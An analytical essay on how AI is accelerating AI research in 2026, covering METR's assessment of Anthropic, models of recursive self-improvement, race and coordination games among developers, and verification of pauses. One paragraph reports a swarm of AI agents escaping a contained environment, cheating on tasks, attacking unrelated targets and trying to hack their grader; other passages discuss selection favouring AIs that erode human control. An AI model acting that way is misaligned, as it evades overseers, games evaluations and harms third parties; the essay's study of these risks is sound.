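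According to OpenAI's November update, agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents in a day. These results are compatible with the September announcement, because OpenAI's definition of an intern includes no success rate. Agents that can sometimes do three days' work alone, but fail more than half of half-day tasks, still need a good deal of supervision.

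### Choosing problems and judging results

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic describes a similar division of labour. Claude performs best when someone else has set the goal and chosen how to measure success. In one test that Anthropic repeats for every release, the model is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these gains depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs won't speed up by nearly as much.

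Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can decide what to try next. It searched records of its researchers' work for moments when a person had taken an unproductive detour, and found 129. It then showed Claude models the work up to each detour and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person or the AI had the better idea. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

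This comparison favours the AI, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A company that handed every such decision to Claude would do better at the first kind of moment and worse at the second, and nobody knows beforehand which kind they are in. For now, Claude may be most useful as a second opinion when a researcher is stuck. The result fits the models' weak results on *TASTE*, the benchmark of research judgement.

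Anthropic replies that progress in AI rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude can do much of that. Its conservative forecast is that people will keep choosing the direction, but each will steer far more work than before. This is plausible for capabilities research, where benchmarks show whether a change helped, but less so for the parts of alignment research that have no accurate test. Automation could therefore speed up capabilities research before it speeds up alignment research.

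### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Code, agent hours and completed tasks can all increase without better models arriving any sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

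The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for performance on benchmarks. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

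The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on METR's method. Other ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. That may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the best models, and nobody knows how well they predict performance on messier work.

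METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.7 of the increase and other causes about 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not one of those causes, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers at Anthropic told METR that they had seen early signs of it doing so.

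Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Full publication might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. That check would have helped show whether safety research was keeping up.

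Anthropic's public and private estimates of the speed-up from AI differed slightly in emphasis. In August it publicly described the speed-up as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, with a central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

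The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses 2 as a threshold. Under the policy, AI is dramatically accelerating progress when capabilities improve, plausibly because of automation, at twice their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has, as she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An estimate that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 leaves a company a lot of freedom to decide when it has reached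 2.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that, because their labour is only one ingredient. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps. First, a model's ability depends on training computation and software. If computation grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, software progress speeds up by only the square root of the speed-up in labour, so labour has to speed up four to nine times. Third, researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner when they work faster. Cotra thinks that after several months of this the necessary speed-up may be about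 tenfold, though she calls that figure very uncertain.

Kwa (2026), another METR researcher giving his own opinion, had reached a lower figure in July by starting from the code. Engineers at Anthropic were merging eight times as much as before. In the simplest of his models, a researcher's total output rises by

U = Mᵝ

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If they spent half their time on it and AI helped with nothing else, their output would rise by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The increase could be smaller if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. Kwa's correction for that, based on an old and rather uncertain measurement, brings the figure down to about two.

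He then uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The rule gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output makes research and development about 1.8 times as fast (2.83⁰·⁵⁵), and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold increase. The same doubling could therefore mean that Anthropic's researchers are working 3.5 or ten times as fast, depending on the model, and METR's assessment doesn't establish which model is right.

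Asking the researchers doesn't settle it either. In March, 130 of them gave a median estimate of a fourfold increase in output with Mythos Preview, and Cotra reports that staff using newer internal models informally estimated an increase of about twelvefold. When Anthropic relied on such a survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) objected that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. People also judge their own speed poorly. In an early-2025 trial that Kwa recounts, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Today's agents are far better than the tools in that trial, but the developers' mistake is a reason to distrust the twelvefold estimates.

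### When better software does the research

Acceleration could feed on itself, since better models do more research and so produce still better models. Some economic models predict that automating AI research would squeeze many years of progress into months, as METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions. The simplest version has one equation:

S = k × Eʳ

S is the level of software, meaning how much useful ability developers can get from a given amount of hardware. E is the total research effort put into the software so far, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly S responds to increases in E. To double S, researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r), which is 1.59 if r is 1.5 and 2.69 if r is 0.7.

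Now suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware never changes. When software becomes twice as good, the same chips supply research effort twice as fast. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one did, and that effort arrives at double the rate, so

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is above 1, each doubling needs less than twice the effort of the one before, so AI completes it in less time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

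| r | New effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | First three doublings, in months | Time until software is eight times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 12, 9.5, 7.6 | 29 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12 | 36 months |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 12, 16, 22 | 50 months |

If the trend in the top row continued, the doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 58 months. That is impossible, so something must slow the process before then, such as a physical limit or a shortage of good ideas, but the model doesn't predict when.

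An r below 1 also doesn't rule out rapid progress, because r determines whether the loop speeds up or slows down, not how fast it starts. If full automation cut the first doubling from 12 months to one, software would double five times in ten months even with r at 0.7. Each doubling would take longer than the last, but the pace would still be much too fast for people who need months to examine each model.

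Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing the growth of software with the growth of the effort behind it, but the result is sensitive to small errors. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort had grown 2.5-fold a year. If software had become three times as good each year, r would be about 1.2, and if it had become only twice as good, about 0.76. Estimates of software progress could easily differ that much. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help narrow the range, but Anthropic redacted them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported finding no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is mild evidence against a very low r, but it doesn't show whether r is above or below 1.

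### Work that stays at human speed

The model assumes full automation, and Anthropic found none in any of the work it measured. As long as people do part of the research, Amdahl's law limits how fast the whole can go. The law comes from computing, where it describes what happens when a programmer speeds up one part of a program:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. A research project might take ten months, with nine months of work that AI can do and one month of decisions that only people can make. If AI does its part 20 times as fast, the project takes 1.45 months, which makes it 6.9 times as fast as before. Even if AI took no time, the decisions would still take a month, so the project could be at most ten times as fast.

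Under this law, if Anthropic's 26% were a share of researchers' time and Claude did all of that work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To reach Cotra's tenfold, people and Claude would also have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. They may have sped that work up considerably, since Claude collaborates on most of it, and Claude's share has probably grown since August. Still, this is a reason to suspect that a factor of ten is too high.

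Kwa argues against applying the law too strictly. If coding took half of researchers' time, and each experiment needed a fixed amount of code and thought, engineers could have used at most twice as much code, however fast Claude wrote it, but they merged eight times as much. He infers that plentiful code can partly replace other work, for example by letting people test ideas they would once have had to think through. The alternative explanation is that much of the code is barely useful. Kwa gives examples from METR, including a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

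The smaller the share of work left to people, the more each further reduction raises the maximum speed-up. Cutting that share from a tenth to a hundredth would raise the maximum from ten times to a hundred. A company could therefore automate steadily for years with modest results, then speed up sharply as it automated the last few tasks. Anthropic expects people to spend most of their time setting the direction, which it puts at a single-digit percentage of the work. That share would allow a speed-up of more than ten times. But the bottleneck may be elsewhere, and human review of code has already become one.

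Computing power limits the loop differently, because it would remain scarce even if no people were involved. The model above assumes that twice as much AI labour produces twice as much research. If experiments matter as much as labour and the number of chips is fixed, as in Cotra's calculation, twice the labour produces only about 1.4 times as much research. Each doubling is then shorter than the last only if r is above 2. With r at 1.5, the doublings would get shorter in the model above, but here they would get longer, taking 12, 13.5 and 15 months.

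One reply is that better software can also reduce the computation each experiment needs. An algorithm that trains a model with half the computation lets researchers run twice as many experiments of the same size. Another is that companies keep buying chips. Kwa estimates that computing power grows threefold a year, which by itself would raise the effective input to research about 1.6-fold annually. Anthropic names chip production and the expansion of electricity grids as possible limits, but thinks a stall unlikely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

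### Forecasts of when the loop closes

Expectations changed quickly in 2026. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a median of four years until AI could automate coding and five until it matched human researchers at AI research and development. It estimated that AI was speeding up researchers' labour only about 1.55 times, and that a real fourfold speed-up would make progress 1.75 times as fast and cut the medians to about 1.3 and 2.5 years. METR's figures imply that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. Under April's shorter medians, that pace points to automated coding in the second half of 2027 and parity with human researchers in late 2028.

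Others expect it sooner. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Both forecasts assume that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones. OpenAI's agents do well at checking training runs but badly at complex inference code, which suggests that some tasks take much longer to automate than others.

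Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast but also getting harder to measure. So outsiders will increasingly depend on what the companies choose to disclose. Anthropic has not said how close it is to fully autonomous model improvement, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

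OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says the system would work under human supervision. Meeting that target would therefore not close the loop unless the company also decided to remove the supervisors.

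## Why developers may build closed-loop systems anyway

Removing the supervisors would save OpenAI time and money, and the saving would grow as its agents improved. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made an early version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a reply to people who hoped that companies would build only "tool AIs", which give advice and leave people to act. He expected agents to displace such tools if they were much faster or cheaper, even if they were worse in many other ways.

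### What a company gains by removing people

One of Gwern's examples is automated trading. Suppose a program takes one second to choose a trade and a person takes another second to approve it. Removing the person makes the firm twice as fast. If better software then cuts the program's time to a tenth of a second, removing the person makes the firm 11 times as fast, because the approval now accounts for most of the delay. Gwern observes that a firm that can't wait for human approval will also struggle to step in when something goes wrong. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

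Human checking can also cost more than the agent being checked. Anthropic's alignment agents cost $22 an hour in April. If an engineer who earns $100 an hour spent 15 minutes checking each hour of an agent's work, the checking would cost $25.

Human involvement can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the players mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. This agrees with the experiments in which human-AI teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task.

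Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,024 temperature settings that melts a material. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and finish in 10 tests, while one that must list its tests in advance needs 1,023 to be sure of the answer. If a person takes a day to approve each test, the 10 tests take at least 10 days.

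Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools, because an agent can always choose not to act and do whatever the tool would have done. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also covers only what an agent can do, and an agent that could refrain from a harmful action may still take it. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there".

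### Selection among developers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that this pressure can work even if no company changes its mind. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he applies the three conditions for natural selection to AI: designs vary, new systems resemble earlier ones, and some designs spread faster than others. AI meets all three because developers try many designs and copy whatever succeeds.

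If 5% of AI research runs without human checkpoints, and that part grows by 50% a year relative to the rest, it will make up 75% of the total after ten years. This can happen even if every company that began with checkpoints keeps them, because those companies become a smaller part of the industry.

Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" systems, meaning systems with traits that spread their influence at people's expense, even without bad intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AIs that help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. Developers keep the successors because they perform well, and people lose some control.

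The weakness in this argument is that people can change what selection rewards. Airlines compete fiercely but still put two pilots in the cockpit, because regulators require them and passengers won't fly with an airline that crashes. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, observes that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, too few for selection to work as smoothly as it does among bacteria, so what each company decides and expects the others to do matters more.

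### Two games that need different remedies

In this example, two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to keep or drop their human checkpoints. The numbers below are the values each developer places on an outcome, counting both profit and danger, with A's value first. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B keeps checkpoints | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps checkpoints** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
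| **A drops them** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its checkpoints, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its checkpoints, A gets 1 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping them. Dropping is better for A either way, and B reasons the same way, so both drop their checkpoints and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have gotten if both had kept them.

The second table shows an assurance game. The only difference from the first is that each developer would rather both be safe than take the lead alone, perhaps because each takes the danger more seriously.

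| | B keeps checkpoints | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps checkpoints** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A drops them** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to keep its checkpoints if B keeps its own, but still does best to drop them if B does. Its decision depends on q, the probability that B will keep its checkpoints. Keeping is worth 4q to A on average, and dropping is worth 3q + (1 − q), so keeping is better when q is above one half. A developer that thinks its rival has a 40% chance of keeping its checkpoints will drop its own, although both would prefer that neither did. If inspectors then raise that estimate to 90%, the developer will keep them, so verification alone can be enough to preserve the checkpoints in this game.

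In the prisoner's dilemma, verification alone can't be enough. If q is the probability that B keeps its checkpoints, A gets 3q from keeping its own and 3q + 1 from dropping them. Dropping them is better by 1 even if A is certain that B will keep its checkpoints, so verification would only confirm that A could get ahead. The developers would also need a penalty for dropping checkpoints, worth more than 1 in this example, which a government or a contract could impose.

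Repetition can supply the penalty if the developers meet again. Suppose each promises to keep its checkpoints until the other drops them, and to drop them for good after that. Let δ be the probability that the contest goes on to another round. Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

which requires δ to be at least one third. This works only if each developer can see what the other did. If a breach goes unnoticed for two rounds, the cheat collects 4 twice, and δ must be at least 0.58. A closed loop that improves very quickly could also lower δ, since a developer that expects a few months' lead to settle the contest has no later rounds to worry about.

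Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the companies seem to see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. That assurance would be enough in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. An Anthropic essay also describes both games. Anthropic expects it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did, as a developer in an assurance game would, but warns that the incentive to defect quietly would be enormous, as it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies' incentives may well differ, and an agreement has to hold for the company most tempted to cheat.

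### A race with more teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build AI between any number of teams. Each team has a skill c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can make up for lower skill by taking less care. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

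Suppose all the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth s(1 − e). It will accept second place as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

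The table applies these rules to teams with full enmity and a μ of 2, so differences in skill can count for up to twice as much as differences in safety.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in all three rows, because the leader's margin over the runner-up tends to shrink. There is an exception when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than safety. Adding teams then makes a very skilled winner more likely, and such a team can be careful and still win.

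More surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's progress, because each then chooses its level of safety for an average race. When they can see that a race is close, they take fewer precautions. If the model is right, publishing every company's progress could be dangerous, especially when, as Amodei says, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This gives some justification for Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment.

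The finding applies to knowledge of developers' skill. An inspector could give the assurance that the second game requires by confirming that a rival still had its checkpoints, without revealing how good the rival's models were and therefore how close the race was. However, the model of the race has only one round and one winner, and its percentages depend on invented values, so it is more useful for showing which changes make a race safer than for estimating how dangerous the present one is.

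### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its critics raised that decision again in November, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. A developer that expected its rivals to continue would drop such commitments in either game.

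In June, Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer fits an assurance game, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic is in one, because Anthropic gave up nothing by making it, and even a company that planned to cheat would like its rivals to stop.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard replied with a proposal, quoted by Willison (2026), that the company with the top model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard says that the frontier then could not advance, by definition. But the second-placed company could advance it by using the leader's model to build a better one, and the restriction would then pass to that company. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself. He was pointing out that Anthropic, which said it wanted one, had kept its best model for its own research.

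In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game, where a developer has to believe both that its rivals prefer shared safety and that they believe it does too.

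Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on 12 September. He wrote it because of how fast AI was now improving AI and because of an attack over the summer on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks, attacked targets unrelated to their work and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

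He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, an arrangement some bank regulators already have. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government help because some agreements between competitors to slow down may be illegal.

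Martin reports that within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that development should slow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to admit evaluators and said that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). His opposition left a serious gap in the agreement because, in both games, one rival's refusal to slow down gives the others a reason to refuse too.

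President Trump also pushed back, as his administration doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China. On 29 September he brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia together to sign a much milder agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document provides for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord may give the signatories a little more confidence in one another, but it has no penalty to deter a company in a prisoner's dilemma from defecting. Amodei called it only a start. On the same day, OpenAI introduced a range of products meant to make its AI more persistent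 and independent.

China is the hardest rival to include in an agreement. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison assumes that a slightly slower country stays roughly as secure as before. That would be false if the first country to close the loop gained a lasting advantage, because a small loss of speed could then decide which country gained it.

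Amodei also wants the United States to keep its restrictions on chip exports to China. In the race model, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, so the restrictions could help. They could also increase the enmity between the two countries, which makes both less careful. In September the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which can reduce the risk of misunderstanding but doesn't restrict what either country builds.

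Investors add to the pressure. AI shares fell after the September calls for a slowdown. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, and McQue (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics think the listing will test its commitment to safety. Nolan (2026) puts the company's value at $1 trillion in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* and says it is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

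Anthropic slowed down a little despite the listing. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the pretraining delay, which will last at least six weeks.

| Commitment in 2026 | Who made it | What it costs them | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To slow down if others verifiably do (June) | Anthropic | Nothing until others slow down | Nobody yet |
| To admit outside evaluators (September) | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Some secrecy | The evaluators |
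| White House Accord (September) | Six companies | Some outside auditing | Evaluators and company boards |
| To delay pretraining and wait 14 days (November) | Anthropic | At least six weeks, and two weeks per model | Evaluators inside Anthropic |

The last row is the best evidence that the companies are not in a simple prisoner's dilemma, where none would make a concession without getting something in return. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But securing its weights during the delay is also in Anthropic's own interest. Neither measure required anything of a rival, and as of early December no law required any frontier developer to slow down.

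Amodei gives another reason careful conduct can benefit a company, which he calls a "race to the top". Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. In terms of the tables, attracting staff this way raises the value of keeping checkpoints. OpenAI's quick agreement to admit evaluators fits this account. But the effect should be strongest for practices that are easy to adopt, and removing the last human checkpoint may one day benefit a company far more than a few good recruits would.

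### Whether competition excuses the choice

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that serves its interests and using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public.

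The signers have little else in common. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon is known online for wanting it to go faster. Their agreement suggests that Anthropic's position looks inconsistent to people with very different views, but it doesn't settle what the company should do. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) objects to the gap between the company's branding and what it builds. Anthropic could close that gap by stopping its work on automated research or by no longer calling itself safe, but only stopping the work would reduce the danger.

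Anthropic replies that a pause by one company would do little except change who leads, but this understates what a pause could do. If the leader is three months ahead and stops, the frontier stays roughly where it is until another company catches up, which may take most of three months. In the race model, if one of five ignorant teams drops out, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. However, the model treats all teams as equally careful, while Anthropic's case for staying depends on its being more careful than the company that would replace it. The signers dispute that Anthropic is more careful.

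The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of Anthropic's position in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the advice that people at frontier companies should stop building dangerous AI and warn the public. Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone accepts, including governments. His second is a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). If both fail, he wants to keep open a "plan C", in which those companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe before rivals catch up.

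Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C is equivalent to the nationalist argument for winning the race, because both rest on the claim that "we are the good guys". He says he holds this view with medium confidence. The objection identifies a real problem, because if two companies each believe they are the more careful one, the argument gives both a reason to race, even though at least one of them must be mistaken. The companies can't settle which is more careful by consulting their own intentions, though an outsider who could compare their safety records might.

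Others reject the appeal to competition on principle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world must take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before the point of no return, a 14-day wait for each would delay that point by 84 days. On this view, Anthropic should adopt the longer 60-to-90-day wait now instead of asking Congress to impose it on everyone.

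The disagreement is partly about a choice that companies don't have to make, because a company can pause without committing to stay paused. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026), a safety researcher who also signed the November statement, proposes that a company announce a pause on its own terms, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals don't follow. Irving points out that a company can define a pause for itself far more easily than several companies can agree on a definition. The plan also limits what the company loses if it misjudges its rivals. If they were waiting for someone to go first, as in an assurance game, they could follow.

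He acknowledges that a company would have to decide whether its rivals had responded, perhaps from rumours and ambiguous announcements, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. A fixed date for resuming would help, though a rival that knew the date could wait for it.

Competition is therefore a fair reason to refuse an indefinite pause that nobody else would join, but a poor reason to refuse a short one with a public condition, because Anthropic has already shown it can give up six weeks. The November delay is close to what Irving describes, except that Amodei has tied any extension to Anthropic's own progress on safety and security. If he had also invited the other companies to match the delay, their answers would have been some evidence of which game they were playing.

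### What an agreement would have to verify

Anthropic says a credible pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. Any agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Checking compliance with an agreement would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. A missile silo is large, fixed and built for one purpose, so a satellite can photograph it and a treaty can limit missiles partly by counting launchers. A data centre can be used to train a model for part of the year and to answer customers' questions for the rest, and it looks much the same from above in either case. A developer can finish a training run in a few months and copy the resulting model onto a few disks. Anthropic points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear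 Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify an agreement on a complex technology, but says that such arrangements took decades to build.

The largest runs are still difficult to hide completely. If inspectors could account for 95% of the work done by a company's 500,000 chips, the remainder would equal the work of 25,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, those chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ operations, the limit Aguirre proposes for a single system. A company couldn't secretly train a system of that size between two ordinary releases unless it had an undeclared data centre, so inspectors would have to trace chips from the factories that make them as well as visit the buildings that companies declare.

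Automated research is easier to hide because much of it consists of small experiments and agents writing code. In a month, those 25,000 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for many small experiments. During a waiting period, the company may still run its new model for other purposes, and metering the chips wouldn't show whether an agent is fixing a billing system or designing a training method. Someone would have to read the work to find out, and even then safety research can be hard to separate from capabilities research.

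Amodei's evaluators are meant to have that kind of access. They could compare a company's records of its chips with its research plans, look at what its agents have been doing and talk to its staff. They would need many more people than METR had at Anthropic in the autumn. They would also learn how good each company's models were, and in the race model that knowledge could do harm if it reached a competitor. The risk would be greatest between countries, because a Chinese inspector at Anthropic or an American one at a Chinese developer could learn techniques as well as check for breaches. An agreement could reduce this risk by having inspectors report only whether a developer had complied.

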